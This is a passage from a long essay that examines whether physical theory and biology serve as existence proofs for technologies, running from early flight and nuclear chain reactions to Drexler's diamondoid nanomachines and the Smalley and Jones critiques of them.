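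They also needed practice. Wright calculated that Lilienthal had spent only about five hours in the air in five years, and compared this with trying to master shorthand in an hour a year. He planned to hang his glider by a rope from a 150-foot tower so that he could practise for hours at a time. In a letter that Shapell describes, Orville called the brothers' later gliding trials at Kitty Hawk, North Carolina, the "laboratory work" that made their powered machine possible. The brothers also found that the published figures for air pressure on wings were unreliable, and built a wind tunnel to measure their own.

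The Wright brothers' Flyer of December 1903 had little in common with a bird apart from the curve and twist of its wings. It had two fixed wings, one above the other, and a petrol engine of about 12 horsepower that drove two propellers at the back. The brothers' father gave the total wing area as 510 square feet in a description reproduced by Smithsonian Education.

Separating the five kinds of information helps explain why aircraft took centuries to invent. Birds were proof that flight was possible, but inventors also needed light engines, reliable measurements and a safe way to practise, which studying birds could not provide. Some of these did not exist before the nineteenth century. Yudkowsky and Soares use the many unworkable aircraft designs of earlier centuries to argue that a working design can be hard to find without being impossible. The history supports them on that point, and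 it also shows that the search can take centuries even with a working example in view.

### Newcomb's doubts

Simon Newcomb, one of the best-known American astronomers of the time, rejected the argument from birds in a magazine essay. He wrote, "The example of the bird does not prove that man can fly." He was answering the optimist's argument that people must eventually fly because they have surpassed animals in almost everything else and understand natural law, which birds do not. The essay appeared on 22 October 1903, according to Today in Science History, eight weeks before the Flyer flew. Project Gutenberg's *Side-lights on Astronomy and Kindred Fields* contains a version of it.

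Newcomb gives several reasons why flight is harder for a machine than for a bird. A bird's own brain controls its flight, whereas a machine has to carry a pilot, who at 150 pounds weighs more than any flying bird. He also says that muscle responds in ways no engine can imitate. Finally, the machine stays up only while it moves, so he cannot see how it would land without falling "a dead mass".

Newcomb's main argument was about scale. Doubling every dimension of a flying machine multiplies its weight by eight but its wing area by only four, so each square foot of wing must support twice as much. The condor, the largest flying bird he mentions, reportedly struggles to take off after a heavy meal. Two years earlier, in *Is the Airship Coming?*, he had concluded that carrying even one man would require "some new metal or some new force", and that the first successful flyer would be a watchmaker's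 toy able to lift an insect.

Newcomb was right about the logic, since birds showed only that flight was possible at a bird's weight, and a person needs it at ten times that weight or more. But Lilienthal had already carried a man on fixed wings and landed safely many times, which answered the objections about the pilot's weight and the landing. The comparison with muscle mattered only to machines that flapped. The law of scale, as Newcomb noted, applies only to a larger copy of the same design, and the Wrights used a different design from a bird's, with cloth stretched over a light wooden frame braced with wire. The Flyer flew at about 30 miles an hour, far slower than the several hundred feet a second Newcomb had imagined.

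He also drew a lesson from history: inventors almost never solve a problem that defeated their predecessors unless someone first discovers a new agency. He compared flight with squaring the circle, which mathematicians had tried for thousands of years before proving it impossible. An inventor without a proof reasons this way, losing confidence with every failure. The argument would have been stronger if every failed attempt had used the same means, but most earlier inventors had no light engine, so their failures were weak evidence about what someone could build in 1903.

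### Followers who did not believe the news

The Wrights' success should have been a better existence proof than birds for every other inventor, but it convinced only those who believed the reports. In April 1903 Chanute had described the brothers' wing-twisting to the Aéro-Club in Paris, and French experimenters built gliders of their own, with disappointing results. In *Octave Chanute to Wilbur Wright* (April 1905), Chanute joked that the French had first promised to improve on American practice and then, after trying it, "concluded that we were liars". These followers had not raised *p* to 1, and Wright suspected that they doubted the reports of powered flight as well.

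That November, Chanute advised Wilbur to accept publicity for the machine's performance but keep its construction secret. The brothers could then prove to rivals that practical flight was possible without showing them how the machine worked.

According to Callander, the French builder Robert Esnault-Pelterie set out in 1904 to copy the Wrights' glider, but he decided that twisting the wings would weaken them and fitted small movable surfaces to rigid wings instead. The machine flew poorly. Other builders, including the Wrights' American rival Glenn Curtiss, adopted the movable surfaces, now called ailerons, and made them work.

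## Physical theory as an existence proof

The Wright brothers could see from buzzards that flight was possible, but no animal has flown to the Moon, so anyone who wanted to go there had to learn from physics whether the trip was possible. In such cases, a calculation can serve as an existence proof if well-tested laws are enough to show that a device would work.

### A library in a speck of dust

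In *There's Plenty of Room at the Bottom*, the physicist Richard Feynman (1960) calculated how small a library could be. He put the world's books at 24 million volumes, each as long as a volume of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, and estimated that they contain 10¹⁵ bits. Each bit would be a cluster of about 100 atoms of one of two metals, enough that the record would survive if a few atoms moved.

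The library therefore needs 10¹⁷ atoms. Atoms in a metal sit about a quarter of a nanometre apart, so 10¹⁷ of them would fill a cube a little over a tenth of a millimetre wide. Feynman gave the width as 1/200 of an inch, or 0.127 millimetres, which is about the size of the smallest speck of dust that people can see. His example from nature was DNA, which uses only about 50 atoms per bit.

Engineers are still well short of this. If Anyone Builds It compares Feynman's cube with a 2-terabyte microSD card, which holds 17.6 trillion bits, or 1/57 of the library. It gives the size of the card's storage element as "0.6 millimeters per side". A cube of that size has over 100 times the volume of Feynman's, so the card would store its bits about 6,000 times less densely. Even this probably overstates the card's density, because 0.6 millimetres looks more like the thickness of the stacked memory chips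 than their width. Averaged over the whole card, which measures 15 by 11 by 1 millimetres, the density is nearly five million times lower than that of Feynman's cube.

Feynman was describing what the laws of physics allow and did not commit to a method, so the shortfall does not refute him. He suggested one possible method, in which mechanical hands a quarter of normal size would make tools and another set of hands a quarter of *that* size, and so on. He called it "a very long and very difficult program".

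He also offered two prizes of $1,000 and did not expect to wait long for winners. William McLellan, an engineer, won one within a year by making an electric motor 1/64 of an inch across with ordinary tools. The other was for shrinking a page of a book 25,000 times. Physics allowed this too, but nobody won the prize for twenty-five years, until Tom Newman of Stanford wrote a page of Dickens with an electron beam in 1985.

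### Von Neumann's self-copying machine

In the late 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann asked whether a machine could build another as complicated as itself. This seemed paradoxical because a machine that works from a plan must contain the plan. A complete plan of the machine would therefore have to include a plan of the plan, and so on without end.

Von Neumann's solution has four parts: a constructor that builds whatever a tape describes, a copier that duplicates any tape without interpreting it, a controller, and a tape that describes the other three. The controller first makes the constructor build a new constructor, copier and controller from the tape. Then it makes the copier duplicate the tape, and puts the duplicate into the new machine. Because the copier duplicates the tape directly, the tape doesn't have to describe itself, which avoids the regress.

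Cells use the same method. Ribosomes follow genes as instructions, while other enzymes copy the DNA letter by letter. Von Neumann had the idea before James Watson and Francis Crick published the structure of DNA in 1953.

Von Neumann later worked out a detailed design for a self-copying machine on an imaginary grid of squares, each of which can be in any of 29 states and changes by fixed rules. Arthur Burks completed the work and published it in 1966, nine years after von Neumann's death. The design removes any *logical* objection to a self-copying factory, but the proof only covers machines on a grid. Von Neumann started with ready-made parts, so he did not have to explain how to make them out of real molecules. He admitted that this left out half the problem, and perhaps the more important half.

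### Szilard's missing element

Ernest Rutherford, who discovered the atomic nucleus, told a scientific meeting in September 1933 that anyone who expected to get power from transforming atoms was talking "moonshine". Physicists at the time split nuclei by firing protons at them. Each split released energy, but so few protons hit a nucleus that running the beam took far more energy than the splits released.

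Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist living in London, read about the speech in *The Times* and soon thought of a way round the problem. Neutrons have no electric charge, so nuclei do not repel them. If some element gave off two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, the reaction would spread without a beam. If each reaction causes *k* more on average, one reaction becomes *kⁿ* after *n* generations. With *k* = 2, about 81 generations are enough to reach every atom in a kilogram of uranium, but with *k* = 0.99 the reaction dies out.

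The arithmetic was correct, but it depended on an element that nobody had found, and Szilard could not determine from the nuclear theory of 1933 whether one existed. He filed for a patent in 1934 and spent years on the wrong candidates, including beryllium and indium. On 21 December 1938 he wrote to the British Admiralty, which held the patent, that there was no longer any need to maintain it. Days earlier, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann in Berlin had found the first chemical evidence that neutrons split uranium. Experiments in 1939 showed that each split releases more than one neutron on average, and a reactor ran in Chicago in December 1942.

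Rutherford was right about the methods he knew but wrong to rule out all others. Szilard, however, had no existence proof until the experiments of 1939. He had reduced a vague question about atomic power to a precise one about neutrons that could only be settled by experiment.

By 1945 doubters had much less excuse. Freitas and Merkle recount that Admiral William Leahy, speaking as an expert in explosives, told President Truman that the atomic bomb would never go off. They suggest that organic chemists who dismiss molecular assemblers may be making the same mistake. But the evidence for assemblers is weaker, because the bomb's designers had measured the reaction they relied on, while laboratories have tried only a few of the reactions an assembler would need.

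### "Given the right knowledge"

The physicist David Deutsch makes the most general claim of this kind in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), that anything the laws of nature do not forbid is achievable, given the right knowledge. He argues that if people could never bring about some change in matter, however much they knew, that would be a regularity in nature, and its explanation would be a law of nature, or a consequence of one, that forbids the change.

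Even if Deutsch is right, it matters what the right knowledge is and how anyone would get it. For example, anyone who knows a safe's combination of 30 random digits can open it in a minute, but someone guessing a billion combinations a second would need about 16 trillion years on average. Deutsch's principle holds here, because physics permits opening the safe, but it doesn't help the guesser find the combination.

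The principle also applies to the actual laws of nature, which may differ from the laws physicists know. In 1933, nobody knew whether the laws of nature allowed a nuclear chain reaction.

The starting point and the deadline matter too. Physics may allow a factory that makes diamond machinery without allowing anyone to build it within a year from the contents of one biology laboratory. These are different changes in matter, so showing that the first is possible does not show that the second is. Deutsch himself says that creating knowledge takes matter, energy and evidence, all of which an inventor has to obtain.

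*If Anyone Builds It* makes the weaker claim that history suggests there is "often some way to succeed" when a feat is concrete, physics permits it and any method will do. That is reasonable, although history books cover successes such as aeroplanes more than physically possible devices that nobody managed to build.

### Exploratory engineering

Drexler coined the term *exploratory engineering* for calculating what devices physical law allows before anyone has the tools to build them. According to LessWrong's *exploratory engineering* (2010), these designs lead to an understanding of what future manufacturing could produce, rather than to a product as in ordinary engineering.

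His favourite example is the rocket. Futurismic's *Predicting future technologies with Eric Drexler* (2009) quotes him on the early twentieth century, when physicists understood rocket propulsion well but nobody had the metalworking skills to build a large rocket. Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, a Russian schoolteacher, published the key equation in 1903:

*v* = *u* ln(*m₀*/*m₁*)

Here *v* is the speed the rocket gains, *u* is the speed of its exhaust, and *m₀* and *m₁* are its masses with and without fuel. Reaching orbit takes about 9.4 kilometres a second, including losses to gravity and air resistance. Burning hydrogen with oxygen gives an exhaust speed of about 4.5 kilometres a second. The rocket must therefore weigh about eight times as much full as empty, which is difficult but not absurd. The first satellite went up 54 years after the equation appeared.

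*Theoretical Applied Science*, an essay on the method, allows only mature and well-verified laws. It excludes wormholes, because the physics is too new, and dramatic improvements in weather forecasting, because they would need new science as well as better engineering. Szilard's idea of 1933 would have failed this test. Exploratory engineers accept that they will miss some possible inventions in return for being right more often about the ones they include.

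### The method of *Nanosystems*

Drexler's *Nanosystems* (1992) applies these rules to factories built from diamondoid (stiff, densely bonded solids like diamond). It makes a more cautious case than *Engines of Creation*, for a narrower range of machines. Because Drexler wanted to show only that *some* such factory would work, he could choose designs that were easy to analyse and ignore better ones.

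Limiting the materials is one way to do this. Freitas and Merkle consider an atom with three neighbours. If each of the four atoms could be any of about 100 elements, there would be 100 million possible clusters to study. With only carbon and hydrogen, there are at most 16. Drexler also designed computers out of sliding diamond rods because in 1992 they were easier to analyse than electronic ones of the same size. Four years later, he and Merkle analysed a less conservative design and estimated that it would give off 10,000 times less heat per operation.

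Rintamaki (2024), in *A Technical Review Of Nanosystems*, lists the book's main performance figures. One is placing reactive molecules to within about 0.1 nanometres. Heat makes every part jiggle, and for a part held by a spring of stiffness *kₛ* the typical error is

σ = √(*kT*/*kₛ*).

At room temperature, a part with a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre has a positional error of 0.02 nanometres, a tenth of the width of a carbon atom. If the part were a hundred times softer, the error would be an atom's width. The precision therefore depends on very stiff machinery, which is why Drexler wanted diamondoid rather than protein.

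Drexler gives another figure, more than a million operations a second for each device, in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Eric Drexler, January 23, 2015* (2015). He imagines parts spaced 1 nanometre apart and moving at 10 centimetres a second, so that 100 million pass every second, then cuts that rate a hundredfold to allow for the rest of the system. At the reduced rate, a metre-sized factory could make the parts for another one in about 1,000 seconds.

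This assumes enough energy and cooling, which would be hard to supply. Drexler expects energy use on the same scale as extracting metals from ore. Making aluminium takes about 50 million joules per kilogram. If a one-tonne factory needed as much energy per kilogram, copying it in 1,000 seconds would take 50 megawatts, enough for tens of thousands of homes.

The book also describes logic gates that lose less than 10⁻²¹ joules each time they switch, about a quarter of *kT*. Erasing one bit must release at least *kT* ln 2, nearly three times what the gates lose. The gates can therefore lose so little only if they switch without erasing information, so that the computer could in principle run backwards.

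Drexler told Open Philanthropy that soft machines in water are hard to design but fairly simple to make, whereas hard, dry ones are simple to design but nobody can make them yet. So *Nanosystems* covers the machines that are easiest to analyse, which are also some of the hardest to build.

### What a safety margin cannot cover

A hundredfold margin protects well against a motor that runs at a tenth of the planned speed, but not against an effect that the designer left out. If a tool bonds to the workpiece and jams, for example, the device makes nothing, regardless of its planned speed. The chemist Richard Smalley worried that atoms would stick to the tools moving them, and the physicist Richard Jones doubted that parts would stay in position.

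The critics mainly dispute whether anyone can make the components by mechanosynthesis, and some designs leave that step out. *Design of a Primitive Nanofactory* estimates a factory's mass, power and reliability, and concludes that designing it should be within reach of present-day engineering, except for the mechanosynthesis of its components.

Arguments for impossibility have the same weakness. In 1959 physicists had theorems showing a limit on how sharp an electron microscope's images could be. Feynman pointed out that the theorems assumed symmetrical lenses with steady fields, and asked why the fields had to be symmetrical. In the 1990s engineers beat the limit with lenses that were not symmetrical.

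Conservative assumptions can also cause errors when reused for a different purpose. Freitas once calculated that tiny machines living on air and sunlight could multiply fast enough to black out the sky in under three days, and he took this as the fastest possible rate. According to the last footnote of *If Anyone Builds It*'s nanotechnology page, however, he had assumed machines made mostly of radiation shielding because of a false assumption in *Nanosystems* that one radiation strike would disable a machine.

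The objection is sound if the footnote describes the two works correctly. Drexler was trying to show that his machines would work, so exaggerating the danger from radiation made a positive result more convincing. Freitas wanted a maximum speed, and the same exaggeration would make his estimate too low. If shielding made up nine-tenths of a machine, one without it would have a tenth as much material to copy and might multiply about ten times as fast.

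However, "false" is a bit harsh for a deliberately pessimistic assumption, and the footnote gives no figure for how many strikes a machine could survive. It also gives no calculation for its estimate that the true limit might be three hours or thirty days.

### The 2006 review

In 2003 the US Congress asked for a study of whether molecular self-assembly could work as a manufacturing method. In the resulting report, *Molecular Self-Assembly* (2006), a National Research Council committee found self-assembly feasible for materials and simple devices, then considered the broader question of factories that build complex products with molecular precision.

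Self-assembly alone would not be enough, because it has no way to correct errors. Suppose one joint in a million goes wrong. About 37 per cent of products with a million joints would be perfect, but only about one in 22,000 products with ten million joints would be. Complex manufacturing needs steps that remove bad parts along the way, as happens in cells.

The committee did not find a mistake in Drexler's physics. It wrote that the technical arguments "make use of accepted scientific knowledge", but that many of the key ideas had not been demonstrated experimentally. Engineers might readily build large structures with covalent bonds in three dimensions, but only with tools that did not yet exist. Modelling could show that a structure would be stable without showing how to make it.

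It concluded that nobody could reliably predict the speed, error rate or efficiency that such factories would eventually reach, or the best research path towards the most capable ones. It recommended funding researchers who could produce experimental demonstrations. The committee compared the work to Tsiolkovsky's rockets and to space elevators, cables that would carry cargo into orbit. Rockets now fly every week but nobody has built a space elevator, so the comparison leaves the outcome open.

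### A feasible end without a known route

A machine could be stable and useful once finished, even if nobody has a way to build it. A stone arch supports itself once the last stone is in place, but until then it needs a frame, so a builder without wood for the frame cannot build the arch. Molecular factories may have a similar problem if only a molecular factory can make their parts.

Drexler answers that not knowing how to build something is no evidence that it is impossible. In his rocket example, the missing metalworking skills did not cast doubt on the physics. He also tried to find a way to build a diamondoid factory. The last chapter of *Nanosystems* works backwards from the factory to smaller and simpler systems, then to softer machines in liquid, and finally to building blocks that random motion brings together. Freitas and Merkle compare such stages to base camps on a mountain, since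 climbers need to know where the peak is before they can choose a good site for the last camp. They also warn against mistaking seeing the summit for being close to it.

Drexler is right as a point of logic, but rocket engineers had working rockets at every stage. Gunpowder rockets had flown for centuries before Tsiolkovsky, and Robert Goddard launched a liquid-fuel rocket in 1926. The path to a diamondoid factory starts with the ribosome, which exists, and ends with a factory designed on paper, but most of the stages in between are still proposals.

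The economist Robin Hanson accepts the physics and thinks little in *Nanosystems* is likely to be very wrong. But in *My Critique Of Drexler*, on Overcoming Bias, he objects that exploratory engineering shows little about how fast anyone will develop the technology. He guessed that engineers had covered 10 to 30 per cent of the distance in the 27 years since *Engines of Creation*, and that one to three centuries remained. At a constant pace, those percentages imply about 60 to 240 years. One reader replied that the estimate was fair if human minds did all the work, but that machine intelligence could speed it up. That may well be true, but the calculations in *Nanosystems* cannot show by how much.

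## Whether the proof from biology extends to stiff, dry machines

Drexler's route begins with ribosomes, which are soft and work in water, and ends with a stiff, dry factory. Cells contain working examples of soft machines, but the proposals with the highest speeds and strengths use stiff ones.

| | Machines in cells | Machines in *Nanosystems* |
|---|---|---|
| Material | Folded chains, with mostly weak bonds holding the folds | Diamondoid, with covalent bonds in three dimensions |
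| Surroundings | Water | Vacuum |
| What brings parts together | Random motion | Conveyors and arms |
| Effect of heat | Supplies much of the movement | Blurs the position of every part |
| Working examples | Every living cell | None |

### Smalley's fingers

Richard Smalley won a Nobel Prize in 1996 for discovering fullerenes, a family of carbon molecules. He said that *Engines of Creation* got him started in nanotechnology, but he did not believe assemblers were possible. In his 2001 Scientific American article, *Of Chemistry, Love and Nanobots*, he gave "never" as the short answer to how soon such robots would arrive.

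Freitas and Merkle quote Smalley's two objections to the assembler. The first was that its fingers would be too fat. Smalley wrote that in an ordinary reaction, five to fifteen atoms move together in a space no more than a nanometre on each side. Complete control would require a finger for each atom, and the fingers would not fit. A cubic nanometre of diamond contains only about 176 atoms, so ten fingers of twenty atoms each would overfill the space. The second was that the fingers would be sticky. Because they are also made of atoms, the atom they carried would often bond to them, and the assembler could not release it in the right place.

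Drexler answered in an open letter, the first of four in *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003). He wrote that he had never proposed fingers for single atoms. His assembler would position whole reactive molecules, whose atoms need no fingers because they are already bonded to their neighbours. Enzymes and ribosomes don't need such fingers either.

Freitas and Merkle add that many reactions involve only two reactants, so one can sit on a surface while a single tip brings the other. If there were too little room even for that, ordinary chemistry could make parts of 10 to 100 atoms in bulk, and the machine would only have to join them, as ribosomes join amino acids.

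A ribosome also releases the growing protein from its carrier, by replacing the bond between them with a more stable one to the next amino acid. Drexler proposed a dry tool that would release a carbon atom in a different way. The tool would hold the atom by a double bond and push it into a strained double bond on the workpiece, where the atom would form new bonds. The tool would then twist by 90 degrees, breaking half of its double bond to the atom, and pull away, breaking the other half.

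So neither objection holds as a universal law. But a ribosome makes one type of bond and does so in water, and Smalley focused on the water in his next letter.

### Enzymes without water

Smalley agreed that something like an enzyme could do precise chemistry, but asked where the assembler would get its enzymes and whether it would have a living cell inside. He also asked how it would select the right enzyme, hold it properly and detect damage to it. Enzymes work only in water, he wrote, so they cannot build anything that is unstable in water. Biology makes no steel, copper, aluminium, titanium or silicon crystals, and without such materials an assembler could not make a radio or a laser. An assembler that worked without water would need a kind of chemistry that "has eluded us for centuries".

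Drexler replied that his factories would contain no enzymes or cells. Computers would control the machinery, conveyors would carry the parts, and spare machinery would take over when something broke. He called the reactions in such a factory machine-phase chemistry. Molecules meet only when a machine brings them together, which prevents most side reactions. Chemical groups fixed beside the reacting ones could imitate the effects of a solvent or a catalyst.

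The machine could also hold two molecules in the best alignment while they vibrate against each other more than 10¹² times a second. In a millionth of a second they would collide more than a million times, so a reaction that succeeded once in 10,000 collisions would be almost certain to happen. If the reaction gave the wrong product, engineers would change the conditions or choose something else to make.

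Smalley was not persuaded. Pushing two molecules together will cause a reaction, he wrote, but usually not the desired one, because the atoms have to follow a particular path and a robot arm controls only a few of their possible movements. He argued that guiding them takes a large and elaborate arrangement of other atoms, something like an enzyme, which needs a liquid. He had never seen a convincing argument that the reactions that would work reliably made up more than "a very, very short list".

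By this point the two men were disagreeing about how many reactions would work, a much narrower question than whether assemblers are possible. A short list of reactions might be enough, since a machine made only of carbon and hydrogen has few kinds of joint. But the list would have to include every reaction needed to make the machine's own parts, and they could not settle by letter whether it would.

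The Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded, responded that Smalley's claim about water contradicts established facts about enzymes. Smalley did overstate his claim, because some enzymes work in organic solvents. But those enzymes fold in water first and usually keep a little water on their surfaces, so they are weak evidence for chemistry in a vacuum.

Rintamaki thinks Drexler won the debate. Drexler was right that assemblers don't need fingers, but Smalley had the stronger argument about the proof from biology. Drexler used ribosomes to show that assemblers can work without fingers, then described a factory with no ribosomes, enzymes or water. Ribosomes are not an existence proof for that kind of factory, so the case for it has to rest on calculations and experiments.

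### Jones and the physics of small machines

Richard Jones, then a physicist at the University of Sheffield, also doubted rigid machines but did not call them impossible. In *Soft Machines* (2004), which IEET quotes, he accepts biology as "a proof in principle" that molecular machines can handle matter and energy with great precision, but questions what kind of machine that proof supports.

In *The future of nanotechnology* (2004), an article for Physics World, Jones considers the popular picture of a tiny submarine in a blood vessel. Water would feel very different to steer through at that size. The Reynolds number compares the effect of an object's inertia with that of the liquid's viscosity:

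*Re* = *ρvL*/*η*

Here *ρ* is the liquid's density, *η* its viscosity, *v* the object's speed and *L* its length. For a 100-metre submarine moving at 10 metres a second in water, *Re* is about a billion. For a submarine 100 nanometres long moving at a hundredth of a millimetre a second, it is about a millionth. If the motor stopped, the tiny submarine would coast for less than a ten-thousandth of the width of an atom.

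Thermal collisions with water molecules would also turn the submarine in a random direction within about a millisecond, and heat would constantly bend its internal parts. Surface forces are strong at this scale, so the submarine would probably stick to the first thing it touched.

Jones put the contrast into equations at a debate in Nottingham, which *Nanotechnology: radical new science or plus ça change?* (2005) records. Mechanical engineers start from Newton's law, *F* = *ma*, in which a force changes an object's speed. For a protein in water, inertia is negligible and the law becomes roughly

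*γv* = *F* + *R*(*t*),

where *γ* measures friction and *R*(*t*) is the random force from collisions. The protein moves steadily only while something pushes it, and it jitters all the time.

Proteins depend on random motion and sticky surfaces, which let them assemble themselves into complex structures. Muscle proteins are floppy enough for collisions with water to change their shape, which is how a muscle pulls. Jones says ATP synthase is more than 95 per cent efficient and attributes this to how the enzyme exploits its surroundings. Drexler's designs use stiff materials to resist the same effects. Jones thinks the designs break no physical law but work "against the grain", and he considers them the approach least likely to succeed.

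### Replies to Jones

John Storrs Hall of Nanorex, a company that made software for designing molecular machines, drew the opposite lesson from ATP synthase. The enzyme has a motor and a shaft that any mechanical engineer would recognise. Hall argued that physics at the nanometre scale favours mechanical engineering, because bacteria have propellers while animals have neither wheels nor propellers. Hall is right about the parts, but they do not move like a car engine's. In Blanc and Hummer's simulations, thermal motion had to carry the rotor over small energy barriers.

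A better reply is that most of Jones's effects need water, as he acknowledged. A factory with a vacuum inside has no viscosity and no water molecules hitting its parts. David Forrest of the Institute for Molecular Manufacturing described how raw materials could get in. A wheel set in the factory wall has pockets around its rim, each shaped to hold one kind of molecule. Molecules of that kind drift into the pockets from outside, and the wheel turns and delivers them to a conveyor. Molecules that do not fit stay outside.

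Heat would still make every part vibrate. Rintamaki says that *Nanosystems* had already dealt rigorously with Jones's worry about position, and the calculation for a stiff part gave an error of only a tenth of an atom's width. *The hard limits of hard nanotech*, a discussion on LessWrong, adds that researchers have used probe microscopes for decades to position tips with atomic precision at room temperature. This is good evidence that heat does not make precise positioning impossible, but each tip belongs to a large instrument and moves slowly, so we can infer little from it about tiny gears sliding past each other a billion times a second.

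Jones was more worried about contamination. A factory has to take in materials and release products, which could let in stray molecules. A molecule caught between two moving surfaces could break apart and start uncontrolled reactions. He could imagine rigid machines working in an extremely good vacuum at 3 kelvin, but a machine for use in the body would have to keep its surroundings out. Forrest agreed that this would be very difficult with the technology of 2005, but replied that a system able to build with atomic precision could seal itself. That may be true of a finished factory, but it does not help engineers keep the first one clean while they build it.

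Choosing materials is another difficulty. Jones pointed out that diamond alone is not enough, because Drexler's electric motor needs two different metals and an insulator. Philip Moriarty, a physicist at Nottingham, added that metal atoms tend to move around at room temperature. He said that engineers can in principle choose from an enormous range of materials, but that very few might work in practice. Smalley had made a similar point about reactions.

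Supporters relied heavily on computer simulations. Hall argued that stiff machines are easier to simulate because they would complete a cycle in about a nanosecond, whereas many movements in cells take milliseconds. But a simulation's accuracy depends on its force field, the formulas used to calculate the forces between atoms. When the physicist Peter Feibelman said that force fields are typically terrible, Hall largely agreed, and said he would not trust his life to the one he was developing until experiments had confirmed it.

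Hall also said that nobody had found a showstopper, meaning knowledge that proved the machines impossible. Feibelman replied that there were "no showstarters" either. Freitas and Merkle are right that one workable design would prove feasibility, while a proof of impossibility must rule out every design. But critics' failure to rule out every design doesn't mean that one of them works.

In 2005 Jones set supporters six tasks, including simulating components with realistic heat and friction, modelling Drexler's motor atom by atom, designing a pump or valve that admits only the right molecules, and writing a credible plan for building the first machines. He later said some work on the simulations had followed but seemed to have stopped around 2008. Foresight Institute's *What kind of nanomachines will advanced nanotechnology use?* concedes that the issues he raised "remain largely unanswered".

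In *The slow road to digital matter*, written some twenty years after his challenge, Jones still sees little progress. He considers the theory that a hostile scientific establishment blocked the work, and asks why, if it were easy, China would not have done it by now. He says AI might speed up the work if politics were the only obstacle, but it is unclear whether AI would help if the designers had taken the wrong lessons from biology.

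That last step doesn't follow for AI in general. Jones's criticism applies to one family of designs, and an AI that agreed with him could work on soft machines instead. Biology's proof is strongest for soft machines, although the AI could no longer count on the performance figures in *Nanosystems*.

### Why flesh is weaker than diamond

A related argument about materials began in 2023. Yudkowsky had often said that weak forces like static cling hold proteins together, and that machines using covalent bonds instead could be far tougher. A physicist who writes under the name titotal objected that biology is full of covalent bonds, including those along every protein chain. Titotal added that an enzyme needs weak bonds to release its product, because covalent bonds would hold it too tightly.

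Yudkowsky replied that he meant the weakest links. A frame of steel beams joined with sticky tape is only as strong as the tape. Flesh likewise gives way at its weakest bonds, however strong the chains are. He accepted that bone is a harder case. Its ionic bonds are about as strong as the bonds in diamond, so he attributed its weakness mainly to irregularities and fault lines.

The weakest-link argument fits a protein that unravels in heat. It works less well for large pieces of material because many weak bonds can share a load, as bhauth (2023) explains in *re: Yudkowsky on biological materials*. A few dozen hydrogen bonds together have about as much energy as one covalent bond, and a long cellulose fibre in wood has many hydrogen bonds along its sides. Bond energy is also not the same as strength, because the force needed to pull a bond apart depends on how steeply its energy rises as it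 stretches.

Large objects also contain flaws. A crack concentrates the load on the few bonds at its tip, which break and pass the load to the next ones, so most materials fail at a small fraction of the strength calculated from their bonds. Bhauth cites tests on diamond films a quarter of a millimetre thick, which broke at 230 to 410 megapascals. *Nanosystems* predicts more than 50,000 megapascals for large diamondoid parts, so the strongest film reached less than 1 per cent of the predicted strength.

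Strength, the load a material can bear, is also different from toughness, the energy it can absorb before it breaks. Diamond is very hard, but splitting it along smooth planes takes little energy. Engineers who want strong materials therefore often use composites, such as carbon fibres in a softer resin that spreads the load between them. Wood has a similar structure, with cellulose fibres in lignin. Spiders line up covalent bonds along the length of their silk, which can be stronger than steel of the same thickness. When strength was useful, bhauth argues, organisms evolved strong materials.

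One commenter replied that these points apply to the diamond that people can make now. The commenter argued that molecular manufacturing could add structure at every scale to stop cracks, as in spider silk, and that bond strength would then become the limit. This is a fair defence of Yudkowsky's claim that much stronger materials are possible. But spiders make silk from protein, so it is evidence for soft machinery.

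Another commenter asked why strength mattered so much. Tiny machines that consumed trees for energy would not need to build anything taller than a tree, because they could start at the ground. Covalent solids would matter more at temperatures that unravel proteins. People can also already make very strong materials, and this has not given them a decisive technology. Even if Yudkowsky were completely right about diamond, most of the argument about AI would therefore remain open.

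### Could an enzyme make diamond?

The same dispute covered whether enzymes could make diamond, which matters more for Drexler's route because that route has to get from proteins to harder solids. Yudkowsky saw little reason to think such enzymes were physically difficult. Evolution might have missed them, he argued, simply because several changes had to happen at once. Bhauth called this "very wrong" and argued that animals have bones of calcium phosphate because its ions dissolve in water and proteins can carry them to where the bone is growing. Carbon atoms for diamond have no such convenient form.

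Enzymes do join carbon atoms, for example when cells make fats. The trouble comes from the way diamond is put together:

1. A carbon atom can form four bonds, and inside a diamond all four go to other carbon atoms.
2. When enzymes join carbons, they rely on nearby chemical groups, often containing oxygen, to stabilise the half-finished state.
3. In many of these reactions a hydrogen atom moves and two atoms briefly share a double bond.
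4. A typical growth site on diamond is a carbon with three bonds fixed in the lattice and a hydrogen on the fourth. It has only one bond free to change, so it cannot form a double bond.
5. The enzyme must therefore remove the hydrogen and leave a radical, an atom with an unpaired electron, or something similarly reactive.
6. Such states have high energy, and bhauth argues that enzymes cannot stabilise them while a new carbon is added.

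According to the energy table, pulling a hydrogen off carbon outright takes about 160 *kT*, seven to ten times what one ATP molecule supplies. An enzyme would need another strongly reactive substance to take the hydrogen.

Cells can bond a carbon atom to four others in easier circumstances than a diamond surface presents. Cholesterol contains two such atoms. Enzymes make them from a flexible chain with several double bonds, which folds up and closes into rings, but a diamond surface has no such chain.

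One commenter had first imagined enzymes growing diamond by repeatedly removing hydrogen and adding carbon. The commenter later conceded that the fourth bond made this very hard, but still thought a few routes might exist. An enzyme could remove a pair of electrons along with the hydrogen, leaving a positively charged carbon that attracts the next piece. Cytochrome P450 enzymes already carry out powerful oxidations. But the diamond would block more than half of the space around the site, and the enzyme would have to fit both the oxidising machinery and the new carbon into the rest. A biochemist in the discussion agreed.

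Bhauth has therefore made a strong case against the obvious route but hasn't proved that no enzyme could ever do it. When another reader asked for references, a commenter replied that they are hard to find because no established field studies the question. Drexler's plan could also avoid the problem by starting with easier solids. Diatoms, which are single-celled algae, already grow shells of silica, the main ingredient of glass, in water at ordinary temperatures.

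### Which designs inherit the proof

How much a design gains from biology depends on how far it departs from a cell.

| Design | What cells already show | What needs its own proof |
|---|---|---|
| New protein machines in water | Such machines can work | Each function that no natural protein has |
| Natural motors in artificial frames | The motors work | They keep working outside the cell |
| Synthetic molecules that exploit random motion | The principle works | It works in the new material |
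| Glass or mineral parts that proteins grow | Soft machines can make stiff materials | They can place atoms to an engineer's plan |
| Diamond from enzymes | Enzymes can join carbon atoms | They can do so on a rigid lattice |
| Diamondoid machines in a vacuum | Heat and quantum uncertainty do not rule out all molecular machines | Their chemistry, friction, cleanliness and construction |

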